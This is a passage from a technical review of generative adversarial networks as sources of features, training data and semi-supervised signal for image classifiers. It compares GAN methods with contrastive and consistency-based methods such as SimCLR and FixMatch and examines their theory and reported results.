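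After full training, the largest model reached an FID of 3.98 on ImageNet in a single pass. SiT, a flow-matching model with nearly the same architecture, reached 8.30 with 250 passes. Both results are without guidance, a common technique that steers each sample towards its class. Flow-matching models that work in a different compressed image space do better, with FIDs as low as 1.69, so the advantage over flow matching depends on both models using the same space.

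The explanation remains a hypothesis, as the authors say. FID is weak evidence for it because they computed FID against the training set, so a generator that reproduced the training images would score almost perfectly. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, was 0.78 for their largest single-pass model and 0.67 for DiT, an earlier diffusion model of similar design. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the generator's range, was 0.67 for DiT and 0.53 or 0.54 for some of the adversarial models. The adversarial objective may well lead to a different distribution, but part of the difference appears to be the familiar trade-off between variety and realism.

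## Can a trained GAN's features and samples improve a predictor?

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) suggested that classifiers trained on few labels could reuse what a GAN had learned. The simplest way is to train the GAN first, then train an ordinary predictor on its internal features or generated images. Semi-supervised GANs instead train the generator and the classifier together. GAN features were competitive until about 2019, when other kinds of pretraining overtook them. Generated images have helped mainly when labelled data were scarce or when the generator could draw on information that the labelled set lacked.

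### Features from the discriminator

A discriminator that separates photographs from generated images has to respond to edges, textures and perhaps whole objects, and a classifier might find the same features useful. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) tested this with DCGAN in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained it on ImageNet photographs without labels, then ran CIFAR-10 images through the discriminator. They shrank the outputs of all its convolutional layers to 4 × 4 grids and joined them into a list of 28,672 numbers per image. A linear classifier trained on these lists reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best features from k-means clustering and 84.3% for Exemplar CNN, a network that learned to recognise altered copies of the same image.

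The features were more useful when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, the classifier had a test error of 22.5%, the best result at the time. A network with the discriminator's architecture, trained only on the labelled images, had a validation error of 28.9%. The gap therefore measures the combined value of the extra unlabelled images and the adversarial objective.

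### Encoders that invert the generator

There is a theoretical objection to discriminator features. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half for every image, and it can do so without looking at the image at all. Donahue, Krähenbühl and Darrell (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, therefore took features from a third network. Their bidirectional GAN (BiGAN), which has the same design as ALI, adds an encoder $E$ that maps an image to a noise vector. The discriminator receives pairs:

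$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x,E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z),z))]$$

The encoder pairs a real image $x$ with its code $z = E(x)$, and the generator pairs a noise vector $z$ with the image $x = G(z)$. If a pair satisfies only one of these equations, a perfect discriminator can identify which network produced it. To prevent this, the encoder and generator must produce pairs that satisfy both, which means that $G(E(x)) = x$. The encoder's code must therefore contain enough information for the generator to reconstruct the image.

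An easier way to get an encoder is to train it to recover $z$ from $G(z)$, but such an encoder never receives a real image during training. On MNIST digits, nearest-neighbour classifiers had about 97% accuracy whether they used this encoder, the BiGAN encoder, plain discriminator features or ordinary autoencoders. On ImageNet, Donahue and his co-authors froze all five convolutional layers of the BiGAN encoder and trained new layers on top. Accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 12.0% for random layers and 30.4% for layers trained to predict the relative position of image patches.

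*Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning* (Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) introduced BigBiGAN, which combined this design with BigGAN, a much stronger image generator. BigBiGAN also added separate discriminator scores for the image alone and the code alone. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on frozen features from BigBiGAN and from the methods before and after it.

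| Method | Year | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN | 2016 | AlexNet | 31.0% |
| BigBiGAN | 2019 | ResNet-50 | 56.6% |
| BigBiGAN | 2019 | RevNet-50, four times as wide | 61.3% |
| SimCLR | 2020 | ResNet-50 | 69.3% |
| SimCLR | 2020 | ResNet-50, four times as wide | 76.5% |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | Vision transformer, 7 billion parameters | 88.4% |

Donahue and Simonyan attributed their progress to better image generation, but their experiments only partly support this. Cutting the generator to two thirds of its capacity lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 47.5%, and cutting it to one third lowered accuracy to 43.6% and made training unstable. Changing the encoder had a larger effect. A wider encoder with a higher learning rate raised accuracy from 50.8% to 60.2%. The original BiGAN loss reached 46.7% with the new networks, so much of the improvement since 2016 came from the networks rather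 than the new loss. The experiments do not show how much of that improvement came from the new generator and how much from the new encoder.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which learns features without a generator. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and changing the colours, and trains a network to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. This develops the idea behind Exemplar CNN, which had already beaten DCGAN's features in 2015. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, SimCLR scored almost 13 points higher than BigBiGAN.

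The gap was also large when labels were scarce. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, BigBiGAN's five best guesses included the correct class 55.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for SimCLR with a ResNet-50 and 48.4% for a carefully tuned network trained only on the labels. With 10% of the labels, BigBiGAN reached 78.8%, below the 80.4% of the network trained only on labels. A plausible reason for the gap is that a BiGAN encoder has to keep whatever the generator needs to redraw the image, including details that don't matter for the class, whereas contrastive training discards what varies between altered copies of the same image.

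Self-supervised methods without a GAN have kept improving. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% accuracy for its model, which learned from images alone, and 89.3% for the best model it tested that learned from images paired with text. GAN features are therefore no longer competitive for general image classification.

### Training a classifier on generated images alone

A generator that takes a class as input produces labelled images that any classifier can train on. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, used this to test how much of the data distribution a generator had captured. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the result, and tested it on real photographs. The ResNet-50's accuracy on those photographs is the generator's classification accuracy score.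 If the generator matched the data distribution exactly, the classifier would be as accurate as one trained on real images.

The results below are for 256 × 256 pixel images. Top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is how often any of its five best guesses is right.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
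| Real photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.65% | 65.92% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 77.59% | 38.05 |

BigGAN-deep was the leading GAN for ImageNet, and its images looked almost like photographs. But training a classifier on them instead of real images lowered top-1 accuracy by 30.4 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 25.6. These are relative losses of 41.6% and 27.9%, respectively, though the paper's abstract swaps the two figures. VQ-VAE-2, which was trained by likelihood, had a much worse FID, but classifiers trained on its images were much more accurate.

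Accuracy fell in nearly every class, though by different amounts. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas in the test set. On six classes, including red fox, squirrel monkey and strawberry, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on photographs. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2 images had no class with zero accuracy and did better than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes.

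Mode collapse within classes is a likely cause, and an experiment with BigGAN-deep's noise supports this. Restricting the noise to a narrow range around its average makes the images more typical but less varied. At the narrowest setting, the Inception Score was 339, higher than the 332 for real photographs, while top-1 accuracy fell to 5.1%. Across all settings, higher Inception Scores went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.86), and FID was almost unrelated to accuracy. Neither score is therefore a reliable basis for choosing a generator of training data.

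GANs can sometimes do better than models trained by likelihood. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on images from a conditional GAN reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 74.3% and 64.0% for two models that generate images pixel by pixel, and 92.6% for real images. Like FID, this score can't detect a generator that only copies the training set.

In practice, people who have real images would add generated ones to them rather than replace them. Ravuri and Vinyals enlarged the ImageNet training set by 25%, 50% or 100% with generated images. The best setting raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points from 92.97%, but most settings lowered it. The gain came from some of the least varied generated images, which had given the worst results when used alone. When the real photographs already supply variety, the added images mainly need to be realistic.

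### Do generated images add information?

There is a general reason to expect little from a GAN trained on the classifier's own labelled data. Let $S$ be the labelled set, $S'$ the images that the GAN generates after training on $S$, and $\theta$ the true relation between images and labels. The GAN has access only to $S$ and random numbers, so $S'$ can depend on $\theta$ only through $S$. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory,

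$$I(\theta;\, S, S') = I(\theta;\, S)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Once we have the labelled set, the generated images reveal nothing more about how to label an image.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. A model fitted to these flips gives heads a probability of 0.7, and a thousand flips simulated from the model will show about 70% heads. The simulated flips make the estimate look more certain, but they are not new evidence about the coin. If the model also assumes that most coins are nearly fair, its simulated flips will be closer to 50% heads, and that assumption will probably improve an estimate based on them.

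The argument doesn't rule out gains, because no practical classifier extracts all the information in its training set. The assumptions built into a GAN, for example through its convolutional layers, may help the classifier extract more. Ordinary augmentation works in the same way. Flipping a photograph of a cat adds the designer's knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat. If this is right, gains should shrink as the labelled set grows. The 0.2-point gain on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs, fits this prediction.

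A generator can add information if it has a source other than $S$. A simulator is one such source, because its programmers built in knowledge of how labels relate to images. Unlabelled photographs are another, but they show which images are common and not their labels, so they help only if the classes correspond to visible structure in the images.

### A small medical dataset

Medical imaging is a natural place to look for gains from assumptions alone, because experts have to label every case. In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018) used CT images of 182 liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas (benign tumours of blood vessels). They split the lesions into three parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other two.

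Without augmentation, the lesion classifier was right 57% of the time. Adding rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies of the training images raised its accuracy to 78.6%, beyond which more such copies didn't help. Frid-Adar and colleagues then trained a separate DCGAN for each type of lesion on the same images and their altered copies. Adding the generated lesions to the classifier's training data raised accuracy to 85.7%.

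That is 156 lesions classified correctly instead of 143. If the errors of the two classifiers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so the gain of 7 points could be partly luck. The true standard error may be smaller, since both classifiers were tested on the same lesions. But 85.7% was the best of six results for different numbers of generated images, and choosing the best result on the test data exaggerates the gain. Another GAN, which learned all three lesion types together, gave 81.3%.

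The GANs had no outside source of labels, so any real gain from them came from built-in assumptions, as did the much larger gain of over 21 points from rotations and similar changes. This agrees with the prediction about small datasets, although liver scans differ from ImageNet in many ways besides the number of labels.

### Refining images from a simulator

*Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues, 2016) describes SimGAN, a method for using a discriminator when outside information is available. The goal was to estimate gaze direction from a picture of one eye. People find such pictures hard to label, but a simulator called UnityEyes can draw an eye looking in any chosen direction, so its labels are exact. However, a network trained on simulated images may learn details that real photographs lack.

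The generator in SimGAN is a refiner $R$, which takes a simulated image $x$ instead of noise. Its loss has two parts:

$$L_R = -\log\big(1 - D(R(x))\big) + \lambda\,\|R(x) - x\|_1$$

Here $D$ is the probability that an image is refined, so the first term rewards the refiner when the discriminator classifies its output as a real photograph. The second term penalises changes to the pixels, which keeps the eye pointing in the labelled direction. The researchers marked pupil centres by hand in 100 simulated images and their refined versions, and the centres differed by only 1.1 pixels on average, in eyes 55 pixels wide.

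Two further changes made training stable. The discriminator judges small patches of the image separately, so the refiner can't win by exaggerating one feature of the whole picture. The discriminator also trains on a history buffer of earlier refined images:

1. Fill half of each batch of refined images with new output from the refiner, and half with older images from the buffer.
2. Train the discriminator to separate this batch from real photographs.
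3. Replace some randomly chosen images in the buffer with the new ones.

Without a buffer, the discriminator trains only on the refiner's latest output and can lose the ability to detect artefacts from earlier in training. The refiner can then produce those artefacts again. This resembles the circling in the Dirac-GAN.

Shrivastava and colleagues used 1.2 million simulated eyes and 214,000 unlabelled photographs. A network trained on the original simulated images had an average error of 11.2 degrees on real eyes, compared with 7.8 degrees for one trained on refined images and 9.9 degrees for the best earlier method. The unlabelled photographs came from the same collection as the test images, so the refiner adapted to that collection, and the gain might be smaller for other cameras or lighting.

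Without the history buffer, the error was 12.2 degrees, worse than with no refinement. The simulator, labels and unlabelled photographs were the same with and without the buffer. Outside information can therefore improve a predictor, but even with that information, an unstable adversarial signal can make the predictor worse.

Refined images also beat unrefined ones on a second task, locating the joints of a hand in depth images. A predictor trained on refined images came within a set error on 83.3% of test images, compared with 77.7% for one trained on unrefined images. Training on a third as many real labelled images gave 74.5%, slightly better than the 72.4% from an equal number of refined images. The simulator's advantage was that it could easily supply more labelled images.

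### GANs and diffusion models as sources of training data

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, have since replaced GANs in much of image generation. They are slower but usually cover more of the variety in the data, which should make them better sources of training images. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) compares the two kinds of model using the same training data, classes and tests. *SkinGenBench* (2025), which compares a GAN and a diffusion model on skin lesions, also controls for outside data by training both from scratch.

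This control is important because many text-to-image diffusion models are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so their images carry information from outside the classifier's training set. If those images help the classifier more than images from a GAN trained only on the labelled set, the reason may be the extra data rather than the method.

*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) describes images generated by diffusion models as a practical resource for training classifiers, but warns that even these can worsen generalisation when used without selection, because they contain artefacts and differ from real data.

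Training skin disease classifiers on synthetic images has had mixed results, both with GANs and with diffusion models, according to the review of earlier work in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). Among GANs, Mikołajczyk and colleagues (2022) found that images from an unconditional model were nearly as good for training as real ones, while those from a conditional model of the same family made the classifier worse. Ding and colleagues (2021) tried four generators, and only their own conditional GAN improved the classifier. Among diffusion models, Shentu and colleagues (2026) raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that many diffusion images were medically wrong and lowered diagnostic accuracy. After they used expert feedback to correct the model, accuracy improved by 9 to 14 points.

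In another experiment in the same review, dermatologists approved or rejected each generated image. Training with the approved images worked better than training with real images alone or with real images plus all the generated ones. The largest gain was for patients with dark skin, but the comparison included only seven of them. These results fit the information argument well, since an expert's decision about an image adds information about labels. They do not support a general ranking of GANs and diffusion models, because the choice of generator and the checking of its output appear to matter at least as much as the type of model.

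### Predicting test accuracy from generated images

GAN images that are poor for training a classifier can still be good for testing one. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a conditional GAN on a classifier's training set, generated a labelled set at least as large, and measured the classifier's accuracy on it. They used this accuracy, unadjusted, to predict the classifier's accuracy on real test images.

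The predicted accuracy explained 92% of the variation in real test accuracy across classifiers of many architectures on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and 80% on CIFAR-10. One GAN per dataset was enough for all the classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a 2020 competition on predicting the gap between training and test accuracy. It beat all top three teams on four of the six tasks they tried. They left out the other two tasks, on flowers and pets, because small training sets and uneven classes made it hard to train a GAN. So the method has not been shown to work where test data are scarcest, which is where people would most want it.

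This success is surprising because GAN images often have little variety, and Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains it. They found a partial explanation in the internal features of classifiers that had almost perfectly learned their training images. In those features, the generated images were closer to the test images than to the training images, although the GAN had learned only from the training images. A classifier that has memorised its training images may represent them unusually, while representing generated images like any other unseen images.

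The result is compatible with the information argument. Generated images contain no new evidence about the correct labels, but this kind of test only requires images that resemble the training data without repeating it, and labels that are right often enough. Two hundred varied, correctly labelled images can show that a classifier is 80% accurate, though they are far too few to train it.

The predictions depend on the details of GAN training. When Zhang and colleagues cropped and flipped only the real images during GAN training, the predictions became much worse for classifiers that had trained without cropping and flipping. Applying the same changes to both real and generated images gave the best predictions. The method also assumes that future images will come from the same distribution as the training set, so a GAN trained on daylight photographs can't predict how well a classifier will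 do on photographs taken at night.

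## How does a "fake" class help a classifier that has few labels?

One can train a single network as both discriminator and classifier instead of training the GAN first. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues used this design in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) to set records for semi-supervised learning on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Nobody knew at first why it worked, and the generators that produced the best images gave the worst classifiers.

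### The extra class

A classifier for $K$ classes computes a raw score $l_j$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(l_j)$ by the sum of all the exponentials. Salimans and colleagues added a class $K+1$ for generated images, so a digit classifier has ten classes for digits and an eleventh for fakes. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\log p(y\mid x, y\le K)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}\log\big(1-p(K{+}1\mid x)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\log p(K{+}1\mid x)$$

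The first term is the usual classification loss on labelled images. The second applies to unlabelled images and is low when the network puts them in any real class. The third is low when the network puts generated images in the fake class. If $D(x)$ stands for $1-p(K{+}1\mid x)$, the second and third terms together are the original discriminator's objective with its sign reversed.

Adding the same number to all $K+1$ scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so the fake class can have a fixed score of 0. The probability that an image is real is then

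$$D(x) = \frac{Z(x)}{Z(x)+1}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(l_k(x))$$

Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs gives an image a cat score of −2 and a dog score of −3. Then $Z \approx 0.19$ and $D \approx 0.16$, so the image is probably fake. If it is real, it is a cat with probability 0.73. Adding 4 to both scores raises $D$ to 0.91 but leaves the 0.73 unchanged. The GAN terms depend only on $Z$, while the choice between cat and dog depends only on the difference between their scores, so it is not obvious why the GAN terms should improve that choice.

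### Better images, worse classifiers

Salimans and colleagues also changed the generator's objective. In feature matching, the generator no longer tries to raise the discriminator's output. It tries to match the average features of real images:

$$\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}f(G(z))\,\right\|^2$$

Here $f$ is an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The purpose was to stabilise training by keeping the generator from over-adapting to the current discriminator.

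With 100 labelled digits, the resulting classifier got 93 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong. With 20 labels it got 1,677 wrong on average, and the number varied widely between runs. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the error was 8.1%, far below the 22.5% that Radford and colleagues had reached with DCGAN's features. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was 18.6%, compared with 19.6% for CatGAN, an earlier semi-supervised GAN.

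The same paper introduced minibatch discrimination, which lets the discriminator compare the images in a batch and so detect a generator that repeats itself. It produced much better pictures than feature matching did. Online workers asked to separate its digits from real ones were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Feature matching produced digits that were easy to recognise as fake, but it trained a far better classifier. Salimans and colleagues reported that minibatch discrimination "does not work at all" for that purpose, and left the explanation to future work.

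### A perfect generator gives no guidance

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, offered an explanation in two propositions. The first concerns a perfect generator, one with $p_g = p_{data}$, and a network flexible enough to represent any function. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any classifier that is optimal on the labelled images alone, however badly it does on new ones.
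2. At each image, subtract $\log Z(x)$ from all the real-class scores. The new scores have $Z = 1$ everywhere, and the probabilities of cat and dog, given that the image is real, stay the same.
3. With $Z = 1$, the network rates every image as real with probability one half.
4. When the generator is perfect, one half is the best possible answer, so the adjusted network also minimises the GAN terms.

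The adjusted network is therefore optimal for the whole loss but still makes all its earlier classification mistakes. The loss does not favour a classifier that generalises over one that doesn't, so the outcome depends on which solution the training algorithm reaches. The objective gives no reason to expect a benefit from a perfect generator, though this does not mean that such a generator does harm.

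### Filling the gaps between classes

The second proposition describes a generator that does help. The proposition concerns the features $f(x)$ in the last hidden layer, where each class score is a linear function $w_k \cdot f(x)$. Most images of each class lie in a dense region of this feature space. A complement generator covers the rest of a bounded area, and so fills the gaps between the classes.

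Dai and colleagues assumed the following:

- The dense regions of different classes are separate, and a line from one to another passes through a gap.
- Every dense region contains at least one labelled example.
- The trained network classifies all labelled examples correctly.
- At every generated point, all real-class scores are below 0, the score of the fake class.
- At every unlabelled example, at least one real-class score is above 0.

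Given unlimited generated samples, they proved that the network then classifies every point in the dense regions correctly.

To see how the proof works, suppose one feature is below −2 for all cats and above 2 for all dogs, and each class score is a straight-line function of that feature. Only one cat, at −3, and one dog, at 3, have labels. Any boundary between −3 and 3 classifies both of them correctly, including one at 2.5, which would misclassify dogs between 2 and 2.5 as cats.

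Now let generated points fill the gap from −2 to 2, and suppose that the network still classifies a dog at 2.2 as a cat. The cat score is then the highest score at 2.2, and it must be positive because every real image has a positive score for some real class. The cat score is also positive at the labelled cat, at −3. Since the cat score is a straight line, it is positive everywhere between −3 and 2.2, including at 0. But 0 is a generated point, where the cat score has to be negative, so the network cannot make this mistake. A cat score of $-x-2$ and a dog score of $x-2$ meet all the conditions and put the boundary at 0.

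A perfect generator would place its points among the cats and dogs and leave the gap empty, so nothing would prevent a boundary at 2.5.

The proposition depends heavily on its assumptions, especially that the earlier layers have already put cats and dogs in separate regions of feature space. If some dogs lay among the cats, the proposition would not apply. Training has to produce features that separate the classes, and the proposition does not show how it does so.

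### From the theory to a method

On two-dimensional toy data, Dai and colleagues hand-built a complement generator by sampling points evenly from a box and removing those that fell on the data. The classifier's boundaries were then almost perfect. Feature matching had a similar effect, because it is too weak to copy the data exactly and scatters points around them. But it also puts many points on the data, and since it matches only an average, the generator can collapse onto a few points and leave gaps uncovered.

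They therefore gave the generator a new loss:

$$-H(p_g)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\epsilon]\big]+\left\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}f(x)\right\|^2$$

The first term rewards variety, measured by the entropy $H$. The second penalises images that are too probable under a separate density model, PixelCNN++. The third is feature matching, which keeps the generated images near the data. The paper also tests an extra term in the classifier's loss that rewards it for confidently assigning each unlabelled image to one class.

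The best versions made 79.5 errors on MNIST and had error rates of 4.25% on SVHN and 14.41% on CIFAR-10. All three beat the 2016 results, partly because of the new generator and partly because Dai and colleagues added noise to the discriminator's input and changed its dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. With these discriminator changes alone, plain feature matching had a CIFAR-10 error of 16.14%, so the changes account for about 2.5 of the 4.2 points gained. On SVHN they account for 1.3 of 3.9 points.

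The separate tests give stronger evidence for generating varied images than for generating improbable ones. Rewarding variety lowered the SVHN error from 6.83% to 4.63% and produced all of the remaining gain on CIFAR-10. Penalising probable images reduced MNIST errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the standard deviation between runs was about 10. The penalty made almost no difference on SVHN, as expected, because the generated house numbers were already unrealistic. It was not tested on CIFAR-10. The term that rewards the classifier for committing to a class, which enforces one of the theorem's assumptions, improved results on SVHN but worsened them on the other two datasets.

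### Does the generator have to fill every gap?

Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, agreed that the generator will be imperfect but denied that it must be complementary. They started with the first proposition. If the adjustment in step 2 above is chosen so that $Z(x) = p_{data}(x)/p_g(x)$ instead of 1, the network's output is the optimal discriminator for whichever generator is used, and the class probabilities again stay the same. An infinitely flexible network can therefore generalise badly with any generator. The objection is sound, so the first proposition gives no reason to prefer a bad generator, and the case for one has to rest on the second proposition and its assumptions about features.

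They also argued that an imperfect generator arises without any special effort. If the optimal classifier falls short of complete certainty by a small amount $\epsilon$, the generator in the minimax game minimises

$$2\,JSD(p_{data}\,\|\,p_g)-KL(p_{data}\,\|\,p_{data}-\epsilon p_g)-2\log 2$$

The Jensen–Shannon term pulls the generator towards the data and the KL term pushes it away. At $\epsilon = 0$ the generator's distribution matches the data exactly at the solution, but a real classifier is never completely certain. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, larger values of $\epsilon$ moved the generator further from the data, though the two distributions still mostly overlapped. This derivation applies to the original minimax loss and not to feature matching, so it can't explain why feature matching gave better classifiers than minibatch discrimination.

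Their own theorem requires a weaker condition on the generator. For every real point and every wrong class, the line in feature space from that point to some labelled example of the wrong class must pass through a generated point outside the data. In the example with one feature, a single generated point at 0 is enough. With more features, a thin layer of generated points between the classes is enough, and the generator doesn't have to fill the whole gap. Both proofs still require generated points between the classes.

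Liu and Xiang also stated explicitly that every connected part of a class needs at least one labelled example. They illustrated this with three separate circles of points, two belonging to one class and the third to another. With a label in each circle, the classifier learned the right boundary. When one of the two circles in the first class had no label, the classifier's prediction for that circle varied between training runs. Dai and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming a labelled example in every dense region and, implicitly, a single region per class. The 2020 paper offers a weaker sufficient condition, but its experiments used only toy data, so they provide no evidence about which generator works best on photographs.

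### Putting good images to use

If one network is both classifier and discriminator, it should label a convincing generated image of a cat as both "cat" and "fake". Triple GAN, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this conflict by using separate networks for the two roles. Its generator produces an image for a given label, its classifier assigns a label to a given image, and its discriminator estimates whether an image and label belong together. The generated images then serve as extra labelled examples. Because they aren't assigned to a fake class, the argument against a perfect generator does not apply.

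*Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared Triple GAN with the complement generator, using the same generator and classifier architectures for both. The table shows each method's test errors in per cent.

| Dataset | Labels | Complement generator | Triple GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 31.88 | 4.07 (hand-picked labels) |
| MNIST | 50 | 3.76 | 1.32 |
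| MNIST | 100 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.79 | 5.33 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 4.53 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 22.42 | 18.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 18.64 | 18.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 17.11 | 17.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 14.53 | 14.63 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the complement generator is better with a moderate number of labels and Triple GAN with few. The evidence is convincing only for few labels, because the complement generator's advantage with more labels is at most 0.1 points. The most striking result, a 4.07% error with 20 labelled digits, used digits that they chose by hand to be representative. With randomly chosen digits the error was about 23%, partly because some of the labelled 4s looked like 9s, which led the generator to draw 9s instead of 4s.

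Triple GAN's advantage has been attributed to its use of pseudo-labels. The classifier labels some of the unlabelled images, and the discriminator treats these image-label pairs as real. If so, the gain may come as much from the pseudo-labels as from the quality of the generated images.

Both methods were also sensitive to batch size. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the complement generator's error was 6.7% with batches of 20 images, 4.4% with 100 and 5.8% with 400. Triple GAN's error was 7.5% with batches of 20 and 4.7% with 100.

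### Consistency without a generator

By then, methods with no generator had overtaken GANs on photographs. They rest on the assumption that a small change to an image should not change its class. The classifier can therefore learn from an unlabelled image by being trained to make its predictions before and after the change agree.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) looks for the change that alters the prediction most. It is adversarial in the sense of adversarial examples, and has no second network. For each image $x$, labelled or not, it penalises

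$$KL\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big), \qquad r=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}KL\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big)$$

The prediction for the unchanged image acts as the label. Finding $r$ exactly would take a lot of computation, but one gradient step from a random starting direction was enough.

The virtual adversarial training paper used nearly the same small network on photographs as Salimans and colleagues, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Virtual adversarial training had an error of 14.9% on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on SVHN, compared with 18.6% and 8.1% for the GAN with feature matching. Random changes to the images gave 18.6% and 8.4%, so on photographs the original semi-supervised GAN did about as well as adding noise. On MNIST the GAN was still ahead, with an error of 0.93%, compared with 1.36% for virtual adversarial training and 6.81% for random changes.

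Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, improved the predictions that serve as targets. Their method keeps two copies of the classifier. The student, with weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, learns by gradient descent, while the teacher's weights are a running average:

$$\theta'_t=\alpha\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\theta_t$$

Both copies process the same image under different noise, and training reduces the squared difference between their predictions. The average of many recent students is usually more accurate than the latest one, so the student gets better targets than it could produce itself. On SVHN with 500 labels, half a million extra unlabelled images lowered the error from 4.18% to 2.46%.

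Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined consistency with pseudo-labels:

1. Flip or shift an unlabelled image slightly and run it through the classifier.
2. If the highest class probability is at least 0.95, treat that class as the label. Otherwise ignore the image.
3. Distort the original image heavily, for example by changing its colours and covering part of it.
4. Train the classifier to give the distorted image the label from step 2.

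The table compares test errors, in per cent. The second column gives the network and the image changes for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| Method | Network and image changes | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, 2016 | Small, none | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.63 |
| Triple GAN | Small, none | 0.91 | 5.77 | 16.99 |
| Complement generator | Small, none | 0.80 | 4.25 | 14.41 |
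| Virtual adversarial training | Small, none | 1.36 | 6.83 | 14.87 |
| Virtual adversarial training with entropy term | Larger, shifts and flips | – | 3.86 | 10.55 |
| Mean Teacher | Larger, shifts and flips | – | 3.95 | 12.31 |
| Mean Teacher | Residual, shifts and flips | – | – | 6.28 |
| FixMatch | Wide residual, heavy distortion | – | 2.28 | 4.26 |

When both methods used the small network and no image augmentation, the complement generator performed slightly better than virtual adversarial training. Most of the later progress coincided with better networks and stronger augmentation, so the table does not measure the value of consistency alone. For example, using a residual network halved Mean Teacher's error on CIFAR-10 without changing the basic method.

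Still, FixMatch outperformed the GANs by a wide margin. With only 40 labelled images, four per class, it reached an error of 11.4% on CIFAR-10, lower than any GAN in the table achieved with a hundred times as many labels. The choice of labelled images matters, as it did for Triple GAN. With one labelled image per class, FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. When Sohn and colleagues picked the most typical image of each class, the median accuracy was 78%. When they picked outliers, training failed and accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing.

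Heavy distortion is essential to FixMatch. When it was replaced with the slight changes from step 1, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. FixMatch notes that the heavily distorted images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution, and cites Dai and colleagues on the benefit of such images. But the two methods use unrealistic images differently. In FixMatch, a distorted cat keeps the label "cat", which extends the class to new images. In Dai and colleagues' method, a generated image between cats and dogs gets the label "fake", which only marks where the classes end.

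FixMatch's distortions, like ordinary augmentation, add the designer's knowledge about labels. The fake class adds no such knowledge, because its loss on an unlabelled photograph requires only that the classifier assign the photograph to some real class.

### What equal tuning revealed

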